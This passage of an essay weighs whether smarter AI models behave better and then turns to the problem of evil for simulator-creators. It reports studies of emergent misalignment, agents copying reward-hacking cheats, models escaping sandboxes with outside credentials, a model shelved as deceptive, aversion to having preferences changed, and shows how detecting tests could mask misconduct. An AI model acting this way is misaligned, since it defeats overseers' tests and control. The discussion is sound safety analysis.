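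A model's developer explained more of this variation than its size, its generation or whether it was a reasoning model. Among OpenAI's smallest models, cooperation fell from 50.3% to 1.5% over successive generations. Google's rose from 8.3% to 56.8% over a similar period. Both companies' models were becoming more capable, so capability can't explain why cooperation moved in opposite directions. The most likely cause is a difference in training, but companies don't publish enough about their training to confirm this.

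Among models from the same company, larger ones may cooperate more. Anthropic's small Haiku models cooperated about 40% of the time and its larger models about 70%. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 cooperated 48% of the time and GPT-5 Nano almost never. But the large models played only against simple programs, and only once in each combination, while most of the small ones also played against each other. Many models cooperate mainly with partners that cooperate, so the difference in opponents could account for part of the gap.

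The last round of a ten-round game is more revealing than the average across rounds, because nobody can punish a player afterward. Google's Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine and never in round ten, so its cooperation looks instrumental. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in round ten, compared with 10% to 20% for humans. Its cooperation might be intrinsic, but Affonso points out that Claude may instead tend not to reason about how the last round differs.

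More reasoning may also make models more selective about when they cooperate without making them meaner. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) found that cooperation rates varied less among reasoning models than among older models. Their choices depended more on strategy, and displays of emotion no longer had an independent effect. They also seemed better at telling apart games that look alike but reward different behavior.

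### What larger models prefer

Games show what a model does when it has something to gain. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked instead what models want. They gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property, and made them choose one of each pair. Then they looked for a set of scores that would explain the choices. Each outcome *x* gets an average score *μ* and a spread *σ*, and the chance that the model prefers *x* to *y* is

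Φ( (*μₓ* − *μᵧ*) / √(*σₓ*² + *σᵧ*²) )

where Φ turns the gap between two scores into a probability. A gap of zero gives 50%, and a gap as large as the combined spread gives 84%. If a model answered at random, no set of scores would fit its choices well.

The scores fitted larger models better. The largest models also almost never preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. Petersen expected superintelligences to become ethical by making their goals coherent. Models' preferences do seem to be growing more coherent, but it is less clear that they are growing more ethical. GPT-4o's fairly coherent preferences implied that one Japanese life was worth about ten American lives, and that its own well-being mattered more than that of a middle-class American. Mazeika and colleagues note that the same model might deny such preferences if asked directly.

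Reassuringly, larger models more strongly disliked outcomes in which an AI gains power by force, though they were no more or less drawn to peaceful kinds of power. Less reassuringly, they were also more averse to futures in which their own preferences had been reversed. Bostrom predicted that an AI with almost any goal, good or bad, would have this aversion, but disliking such a future on a questionnaire doesn't mean a model would resist a developer who tried to bring it about.

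Larger models' preferences also became more alike. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that this is because the models learned from much the same text, which can also lead them to share its mistakes. Their agreement would be some evidence for moral truths that intelligence can discover if they had reached the same values independently, by reasoning, but the models weren't independent.

### How bad training spreads

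Developers can also make a model worse by accident, and more capable models seem more vulnerable. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers coding requests with code that has hidden security flaws. Nothing in the examples mentioned ethics. Afterward, the model gave harmful answers to a set of unrelated questions about 20% of the time. These included statements that AIs should enslave humans and a suggestion that a user tired of her husband hire a hitman. The original GPT-4o never gave such answers. After the same kind of training, the newer GPT-4.1 gave them about half the time, while weaker models almost never did.

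The model didn't turn bad in this way when the examples included a harmless reason for wanting insecure code, such as teaching a class. Betley and colleagues infer that the effect depends on the apparent intent behind the code, not on the flaws alone. Railton's students judged an act by asking what kind of person would do it, and something similar may be happening here. A model that is good at recognizing the kind of character who sabotages a customer's code may take on that character's other traits.

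Later work makes the effect look rarer and easier to avoid. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out that Betley's team picked eight questions that produced interesting answers, and that the rate was only 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the training on 12 models that anyone can download and used 240 new prompts. Only two models became worse in both attempts, and three more did in one.

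Those two were among the largest, with over 200 billion adjustable parameters each, and larger models tended to be damaged more (the correlation was 0.67). The models usually learned to write insecure code well before their general conduct got worse. In five of the seven cases where it got worse, stopping the training early would have prevented this while keeping at least 90% of the coding skill. Betley's team had doubted that stopping early would help, but they had tracked the training closely in only one, smaller model.

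Safety training seems to offer some protection. Betley and colleagues cite an experiment in which models without it became worse than models that had it. Schreiber and Goldstein found that better-behaved models worsened more, but these models could still end up behaving better than the others.

These experiments come closest so far to testing the effect of intelligence with training held fixed, because large and small models were trained on the same bad examples. The larger models generalized the bad behavior more broadly. If greater intelligence strongly favored kindness, we would expect larger models to be less affected by such training than small ones. The result is more like DeCelles's finding that feeling powerful made moral people less selfish and others more selfish.

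### Whether agents restrain each other

Companies increasingly use AI models in teams, where each agent can see what the others are doing. Cannon hopes that agents of similar power will keep each other honest. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tests whether they do in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents.

The agents had to write programs, but one of each program's automatic tests was faulty and would always fail correct code. An agent could submit honest code, report the faulty test, or cheat to pass it, which the instructions forbade. OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna cheated 7% of the time when it worked alone. In teams that shared a record of everyone's work, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the instructions, which said that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests.

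The cheating then spread from agent to agent. Among agents who could see a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Catching the cheats reduced the spread but didn't stop it. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who saw them still cheated, perhaps because agents can learn how to cheat from a rejected attempt.

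In networks of 256 agents, Vaid planted one agent that always cheated and 64 that never did. Each agent saw the work of six neighbors, with nothing marked as accepted. Of the agents with a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. By the end of the first problem, 30% of the agents that hadn't been planted were cheating when the honest agents said nothing, compared with 12% when the honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test. In smaller teams, one warning reduced the number of cheats from 61 to 12 out of 80, and a second reduced it to two. But when the record already showed an accepted cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

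So agents can restrain or corrupt each other, depending on what they see and who speaks up. This doesn't quite test Cannon's claim, because the agents didn't need each other and nobody lost anything when a teammate cheated. It does show that having many equally powerful agents isn't enough to prevent cheating. It also weakens the idea that an institution could keep its values by letting copies of one mind vote, since here copies of the same model corrupted each other.

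The effect disappeared when the networks moved on to a second problem, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in the experiments. When it could see a cheat that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test all 84 times, so it clearly understood the situation. The developer again seems to matter, though the same developer's models don't always behave better. Vaid mentions another team that found an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

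### Newer models and the tests they recognize

Comparing successive models from one company at least removes the differences between companies. Anthropic tests whether its models stay inside a sandbox, a closed environment meant to confine them. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox in 39% of test scenarios, compared with 3.1% for Mythos 5.2. Kovacs (2026) also reports in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* that the newer model escapes less often in controlled tests.

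Mythos 5.2 is also more capable. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) credits it with solving two open problems in black hole physics. Intelligence and conduct improved together, but Anthropic was trying to improve both. According to the announcement, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards against misuse. If Fable refuses a dangerous request that Mythos would accept, the difference comes from those safeguards, not from greater intelligence or kindness.

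A newer model can also behave worse. In September 2026 Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved its GPT-6.1 Astra model because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within authorized tasks.

Such decisions also distort the public record of how models behave. Suppose companies build 100 models, half of them well behaved, and withhold the 40 bad ones that their tests catch. The public then sees 60 models, of which 83% are good. If better tests later catch 45 of the 50 bad ones, the share rises to 91%, although the models companies build are no better. This resembles Cannon's argument that only compassionate civilizations survive, except that here companies select which models the public sees.

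Models also increasingly suspect that they are being tested. Pogorelec reports that Mythos 5.2 voiced this suspicion more often than other recent Claude models, and that Anthropic thinks this makes its real-world behavior harder to predict. The UK AI Security Institute (2026) found in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment test in 96% of cases.

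To see why this matters, imagine a model that breaks out of its sandbox 39% of the time when it thinks the situation is real, and never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 92% of scenarios, testers will see it break out in

0.39 × 0.08 ≈ 3.1%

of them. In principle, then, the whole improvement from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2 could have come from better detection of tests, with no change in how the model acts when it thinks nobody is checking. Nothing suggests that this is what happened. A model may mention that it could be in a test and then do exactly what it would have done anyway. But the figure alone can't tell us which is true, and a smarter model will usually be better at spotting tests.

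Testers can make scenarios more realistic, or compare how a model behaves when it says it suspects a test with how it behaves when it doesn't. The second method isn't perfect either, because a model can suspect a test without saying so. The best check is how models behave in ordinary use, although the most serious temptations are rare there.

### Why people expect a clever machine to be good

Most people assume that a more intelligent AI will be more moral, without waiting for this evidence. Myers and Everett ran nine experiments with 3,895 people in Britain, many of whom read about an imaginary AI called OmegaAI or a man called Tom. People expected either character to be more moral when the description said the character was highly intelligent.

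This could have been reasonable if "moral" meant knowing what is right, since a smarter machine might well know more about ethics. So in later experiments Myers and Everett asked separately about moral knowledge and moral motivation, such as wanting to help others and avoid harm. They also told people to think of intelligence only as the ability to achieve goals, whatever they were. People still expected a boost in intelligence to make OmegaAI more motivated to do good, by about one standard deviation, roughly twice the change they expected for Tom.

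Part of this may be a general habit of assuming that good qualities go together. In one experiment, people who read that someone was very moral also rated that person as more intelligent. But in the last experiment, people expected a boost in intelligence to make OmegaAI more dangerous as well as more trustworthy.

Myers and Everett accept that this belief may be roughly right about the models people use today, but they worry that people hold it for the wrong reason. Someone who credits intelligence instead of training won't be alarmed if a company under competitive pressure cuts back on safety training, or if someone releases a powerful model that never had any.

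### How to tell intelligence from training

A better experiment would train models of several sizes in three ways, with the same good examples, the same bad examples, or no training in conduct at all. The theories predict different changes in conduct as the models get smarter:

| Theory | No training in conduct | Same good training | Same bad training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence itself improves conduct | Better | Better | Better |
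| Only training matters | No change | No change | No change |
| Intelligence amplifies training | No change | Better | Worse |
| Intelligence makes agents selfish | Worse | Worse | Worse |

The experiments on insecure code belong in the table's last column, and their result, "worse", is consistent with only the bottom two theories. Evidence for the middle column would distinguish between those two. Anthropic's larger models cooperated more than its small ones, which supports amplification if the company trained them all the same way, but outsiders can't check that.

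The researchers would also have to make sure the weaker models were able to misbehave, perhaps by automating part of the task as Yadav and colleagues did. They would have to disguise the tests well enough to fool the smartest model, and include situations like the last round of Affonso's games, where good conduct no longer benefits the model.

The first column is the hardest to fill, because even a language model that hasn't been trained how to behave has still learned from millions of pages by people who praise kindness and condemn cruelty. If it behaved well, it might just be imitating them. To rule this out, researchers would need agents that became intelligent without human writing, for example by learning in simulated worlds. Such agents would also be a better guide to how aliens might behave, since aliens presumably haven't learned from human writing either.

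## What suffering implies about a powerful creator

If a superhuman civilization made our world, we can judge its character partly by what it made. Stephen Law (2024), in *Philosophers on God*, notes that for almost all of human history, a child's chance of reaching adulthood was little better than one in two. Barry Dainton, in *Natural evil*, cites an estimate that cancer still kills about 80,000 children a year. Humans have one copy of a gene that suppresses tumors, while elephants, which rarely get cancer, have twenty. Animals also suffered for hundreds of millions of years before humans existed, so humans can't be blamed for that suffering.

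The problem of evil is the difficulty of reconciling such facts with a good and all-powerful God. The New God Argument has its own version of this problem. Cannon concludes both that superhuman civilizations "probably would be more compassionate than we are" and that one of them "probably created our world". Hardly any of us would give a healthy child leukemia, so a civilization more compassionate than we are presumably wouldn't either. But if it created our world, it chose, or at least accepted, a world where thousands of children get leukemia every year.

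One sick child doesn't refute Cannon, since his God isn't all-powerful. And a civilization could be more compassionate than ours, which runs factory farms, and still do a lot of harm. But the less compassionate the creator is, the less reason anyone has to call it God.

### Pearce's case against kind simulators

David Pearce thinks suffering is a good reason to doubt that we are simulated. In HedWeb's *Objections*, he argues that an "ancestor simulation" sounds like harmless research only because of how we describe it. Rerunning human history with conscious people in it would mean re-creating Auschwitz, slavery and the burning of witches. If computing were cheap, these atrocities might happen again countless times.

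Unless the simulators had infinite computing power, every such world would also take the place of a better one, because they could have used the same computing power to simulate a paradise. Pearce considers the reply that most people are glad to be alive, so a kind creator might rerun our history for the good in it. He suspects that this gladness is partly an inherited bias toward the life we know. Even if he is wrong, a world can be worth creating and still be much worse than the alternative.

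He adds that simulators who were merely curious could model our behavior without making anyone feel anything, as we model the weather. This may not be possible if programs can be conscious, as Bostrom assumes, because a detailed enough model of a person in pain might itself feel pain.

Pearce argues that if posthuman motives are beyond our understanding, we have no reason to expect posthumans to choose to run ancestor simulations out of everything they could do. He concludes that the suffering in our world is strong evidence that our descendants will never run conscious simulations of their ancestors. This is the second of Bostrom's three possibilities, that almost no mature civilization runs such simulations.

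"Almost no" is a demanding standard, though. Even if 999 in 1,000 mature civilizations were too kind to rerun their history, the remaining one could run enough copies to outnumber all the original histories. So Pearce's argument works only if the kind civilizations also stop the others. Otherwise, an unkind civilization could have created us even if nearly all civilizations are kind.

In *The Problem of Evil and the Simulation Hypothesis*, Facal (2024) reaches Pearce's conclusion by appealing to the history of moral progress. He argues that only a cooperative civilization could simulate a world like ours, that cooperation requires altruism, and that altruism tends to spread until it covers even simulated people. The weak step in his argument, as in Cannon's and Railton's, is the one from altruism toward partners to altruism toward outsiders.

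Facal doubts that one malevolent person would have the resources to run our world. On Bostrom's estimates, however, one person might need only a moment on a shared planet-sized computer. Facal's better reply is that any special explanation of why the simulators allow suffering, such as a lone sadist or a secret greater good, adds a detail that makes the story less probable. The suffering needs no elaborate explanation if the simulators don't care much about us.

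### Blaming the programmers

Some philosophers have used the idea that we live in a simulation to defend God. Many theists think God permits murder because he gave people free will, but this doesn't explain earthquakes or cancer, which nobody seems to choose. Dainton suggests that these also result from someone's choices. If imperfect programmers made our world, they are to blame for its diseases, just as the designers of Grand Theft Auto are to blame for its violence. The programmers might have made us for research, amusement or art.

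Crummett (2020), in *The real advantages of the simulation solution*, compares the idea that simulators made our world with the older idea that demons spoiled God's creation. If angels and demons had fought over the laws of nature, the result would probably not support life, because those laws seem to need very precise settings. Crummett likens this to two people fighting over a radio with twelve dials, who would be unlikely to land on a station neither wanted. Simulators don't raise this problem, because they could have built the world they intended. They may have been malicious, or reckless about whether we would be conscious. They may also have been indifferent, which would explain why the world contains so much good as well as so much suffering.

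Cannon can't use this defense, because it depends on blaming the civilization that made our world instead of God, and Cannon identifies that civilization with God.

### Cannon's replies

In *Would It Be Moral to Create a World like Ours?*, Cannon (2012) accepts that nothing justifies any specific evil. But he thinks the *risk* of evil may be justified, because he can't make sense of a world that has opportunities for good but no risk of evil.

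The distinction between evil and the risk of evil is less useful to someone making a whole world. Childhood cancer causes about 80,000 deaths a year, or roughly one for every 1,700 of the year's 140 million or so births. A couple who have a baby take that risk and will probably be lucky, but the maker of the world can be almost certain that about 80,000 children will die every year.

A creator who didn't foresee that children would get sick could still step in after seeing the first cases. Cannon's *Problem of Evil* raises the possibility that our world is like a computer program whose outcome nobody can know without running it, and Dainton also thinks world-makers might have to build a world to find out how it goes. But the creators in Cannon's argument make worlds that emulate their own past, so they would know from their own history that children get sick.

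A creator with limited power might be unable to intervene. This seems more plausible if the creator started a new physical universe than if it simulated our world. Simulators could presumably edit a program they wrote, so Facal treats them as nearly all-powerful within it. A civilization that started a physical universe might have no way to reach inside. That inability would excuse the civilization for not helping, but not for starting the universe if it knew what would happen there.

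Cannon (2020), in *Why Does God Let Bad Things Happen?*, puts more weight on a logical limit. He argues that even God can't remove everything bad, because we couldn't know what is good without knowing what is bad. This could explain why a good world contains some pain, but not why it contains so much. For example, people born since vaccination wiped out smallpox in the 1970s still understand that health is good.

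Cannon also points out that the surest way to prevent all suffering would be to destroy the world. In *Becoming God Can Be Cruel and Irrational* (Cannon, 2012), he suggests that God, like human parents, may care more about flourishing than about avoiding pain. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a kind creator would care only about preventing pain, but it doesn't answer Pearce, whose alternative to our world is a happier one.

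Cannon's most interesting reply is that the evil we see fits only one kind of compassionate creator, one that wants "to create more genuinely compassionate creators" who are independent of it. Such a creator would have to give up control gradually and let the new creators face real dangers and make real choices. Pearce's better world would serve this purpose less well, because its people might be contented but never learn to help anyone.

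This explains some suffering much better than the rest. An adult who recovers from cancer may become more compassionate, but a two-year-old who dies of it doesn't become a creator, and neither does a mouse killed by a cat. Cannon expects the dead to be resurrected, which could give the child another chance, but then the case for the creator's kindness depends on a future nobody has observed.

Cannon concedes that denying God's existence is the answer "warranted by logic and observation", unless we take our practical and moral interests into account. But if a creator does exist, our having those interests doesn't make it any kinder.

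### Are creators like parents?

Cannon argues that anyone who has children, or tries to create artificial life, is complicit in whatever God did wrong by making a world with a risk of evil. Parents know that their child will suffer and die. Most of us don't think they are cruel to have children, so perhaps we shouldn't think a creator is cruel either.

However, a creator chooses the world, whereas parents can't choose a painless one for their child. They can only have a child in this world or not have one, and they may reasonably think that life here is good enough. Law gives the example of teaching his daughter to ride a bicycle and encouraging her to keep trying after she grazed her knees, but he didn't design the road, gravity or her skin.

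When parents do get some control, they use it to prevent suffering. Couples who carry a serious genetic disease often have embryos tested so that their children won't inherit it. If parents could give a baby the elephant's twenty copies of the tumor-suppressing gene with no drawbacks, we would expect them to do it, and we would think badly of them if they refused because they believed cancer builds character. Pearce similarly says that we care for sick children but don't set out to create more of them.

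Cannon compares the creator's gradual withdrawal to the way parents let go of a child. But parents protect a baby from nearly everything and let a teenager make mistakes because the teenager is better able to cope. Disease has killed infants far more often than teenagers, so if the creator is withdrawing gradually, it seems to have withdrawn first from those least able to cope.

The analogy works better if the creator's options were as limited as a parent's. If the only way to make new creators were to start a history like ours and leave it alone, the creator would have to choose between this kind of world and nothing. Cannon would need to show that no gentler history could produce compassionate people. That seems unlikely, since many people grow up kind in safe and loving homes.

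Cannon's other comparison, with people who try to build artificial general intelligence, is closer. Developers choose much about the mind they make and its surroundings, so they would find it harder than parents to explain why they had made a conscious mind that suffered when they could have made a happy one.

### The evil-god challenge

All these replies assume a kind creator and explain why it might permit suffering. *The evil-god challenge* (Law, 2010) asks why we couldn't instead assume a cruel one and explain why it might permit happiness. Earlier philosophers, including Edward Madden and Peter Hare in 1968, had raised similar questions.

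Suppose an all-powerful, all-knowing god wants as much evil as possible. The world seems to contain too much love and laughter for such a god to exist, but a defender could adapt the arguments theists use to explain evil. The defender could say that the god gave us free will because freely chosen cruelty is worse than forced cruelty, and that some people misuse this freedom by being kind. The god gave us children to love so that we would suffer more if they died, and healthy young bodies so that it could slowly take them away.

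Law expects nearly everyone to find this absurd, and he thinks the good in the world is reason enough to reject an evil god. He then asks why the suffering isn't reason enough to reject a good one. John Collins's later paper, *The evil-god challenge*, extends the parody to more of the theist's explanations.

Cannon's reply can be reversed just as easily. A malevolent civilization might want to create genuinely malevolent creators who are independent of it. It would have to give them real freedom and accept the risk that some would turn out kind.

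Page and Baker-Hytch, in *Meeting the evil god challenge*, give the main reply, that good and evil gods are not equally plausible to begin with. They offer several reasons:

1. Badness may be a failure to be what a thing should be, as a bad knife is one that doesn't cut. If so, evil depends on good, and nothing could be both wholly evil and the ultimate source of everything.
2. If nobody can want something without seeing it as good, a being that knows everything about good and evil would never want evil.
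3. A good god would probably create conscious beings in order to love them. A wholly evil one might hate everything, including itself, and create nothing.

The first two help a traditional theist more than they help Cannon. A superhuman civilization is neither the ultimate source of everything nor all-knowing, and it doesn't have to be *wholly* evil to mistreat us. Human torturers exist, so cruel simulators are at least conceivable. The third partly carries over, because cruel civilizations might be less interested in creating worlds. But they might also be more interested, because sadists need victims.

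Page and Baker-Hytch also distinguish a good god from one that wants only to give everyone as much pleasure as possible. A god that wanted only pleasure would make a "bliss-world", and an evil god that wanted only pain would make a "torture-world". Our world is neither, but they think theists can admit this because a good god may want other things besides pleasure.

*Sceptical theism* is the view that humans can't expect to understand a god's reasons. *Sceptical theism and the evil-god challenge* (2018) uses this view to reply to Law, arguing that the good in the world doesn't rule out an evil god, so he has no basis for his comparison. Law objects that if a god's reasons are beyond us, we can't rule out that it has a good reason to deceive us about the past or the external world. If we also can't tell what simulators' reasons are, nothing we see in the world is evidence that they are kind.

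Law asks theists for a separate argument that favors a good creator over a bad one, and Cannon has one. If destructive weapons eliminate cruel civilizations, kind creators could be more common than cruel ones. But many of the surviving civilizations might be indifferent to outsiders, and Law's challenge doesn't address indifferent creators.

### Three kinds of creator

We can use a likelihood table to work out how much the suffering should change our minds. For each kind of creator, we estimate the probability that a conscious world it made would have a mixture of good and bad like ours. We multiply that by the share of created worlds we had expected to come from such creators, then scale the results so they add up to 100%.

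| Kind of creator | Chance its world is like ours | Equal start | After seeing our world | Hopeful start | After seeing our world |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolent | 5% | 33% | 8% | 80% | 34% |
| Indifferent | 50% | 33% | 83% | 15% | 64% |
| Malevolent | 5% | 33% | 8% | 5% | 2% |

The chances and both sets of starting shares are guesses. The "after" columns are calculated from them, so they are no more reliable. The most defensible guess is that an indifferent creator is more likely than the other two to make a mixed world, because it has no reason to remove either the suffering or the joy. Nobody knows whether it is twice as likely or ten times as likely.

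Pearce and Cannon disagree mainly about the 5% chance for benevolent creators, which Pearce would lower. If Cannon's replies persuaded us to raise it to 25%, the benevolent share from the hopeful start would be 72% instead of 34%. That share is above one half as long as the chance is at least about 10%.

The optimistic starting assumption also favors benevolence more than it seems to, because it is about the share of worlds with benevolent creators, not the share of civilizations that are benevolent. Indifferent civilizations might each create far more worlds than benevolent ones, so most worlds could have indifferent creators even if most civilizations were benevolent.

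We can also ask whether anyone made our world. Nature is indifferent too, so we can give an uncreated world with conscious life the same 50% chance of being like ours. We start with even odds that our world had a creator. If all creators were indifferent, the suffering would leave those odds unchanged. If all of them were benevolent, the chance that we had a creator would fall to 9%, or to 33% if we accepted Cannon's replies. Cannon's two conclusions therefore conflict, because the more confident someone is that creators are compassionate, the more strongly suffering counts against our having one.

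Facal says that nobody can quantify how much suffering lowers the probability that we are simulated, partly because the effect depends on how probable we thought a simulation was beforehand. If suffering cut the odds tenfold, someone who began with odds of a million to one in favor of a simulation would still have odds of 100,000 to one. But they should think less well of the simulators, because the figures in the table don't depend on how likely simulators are to exist.
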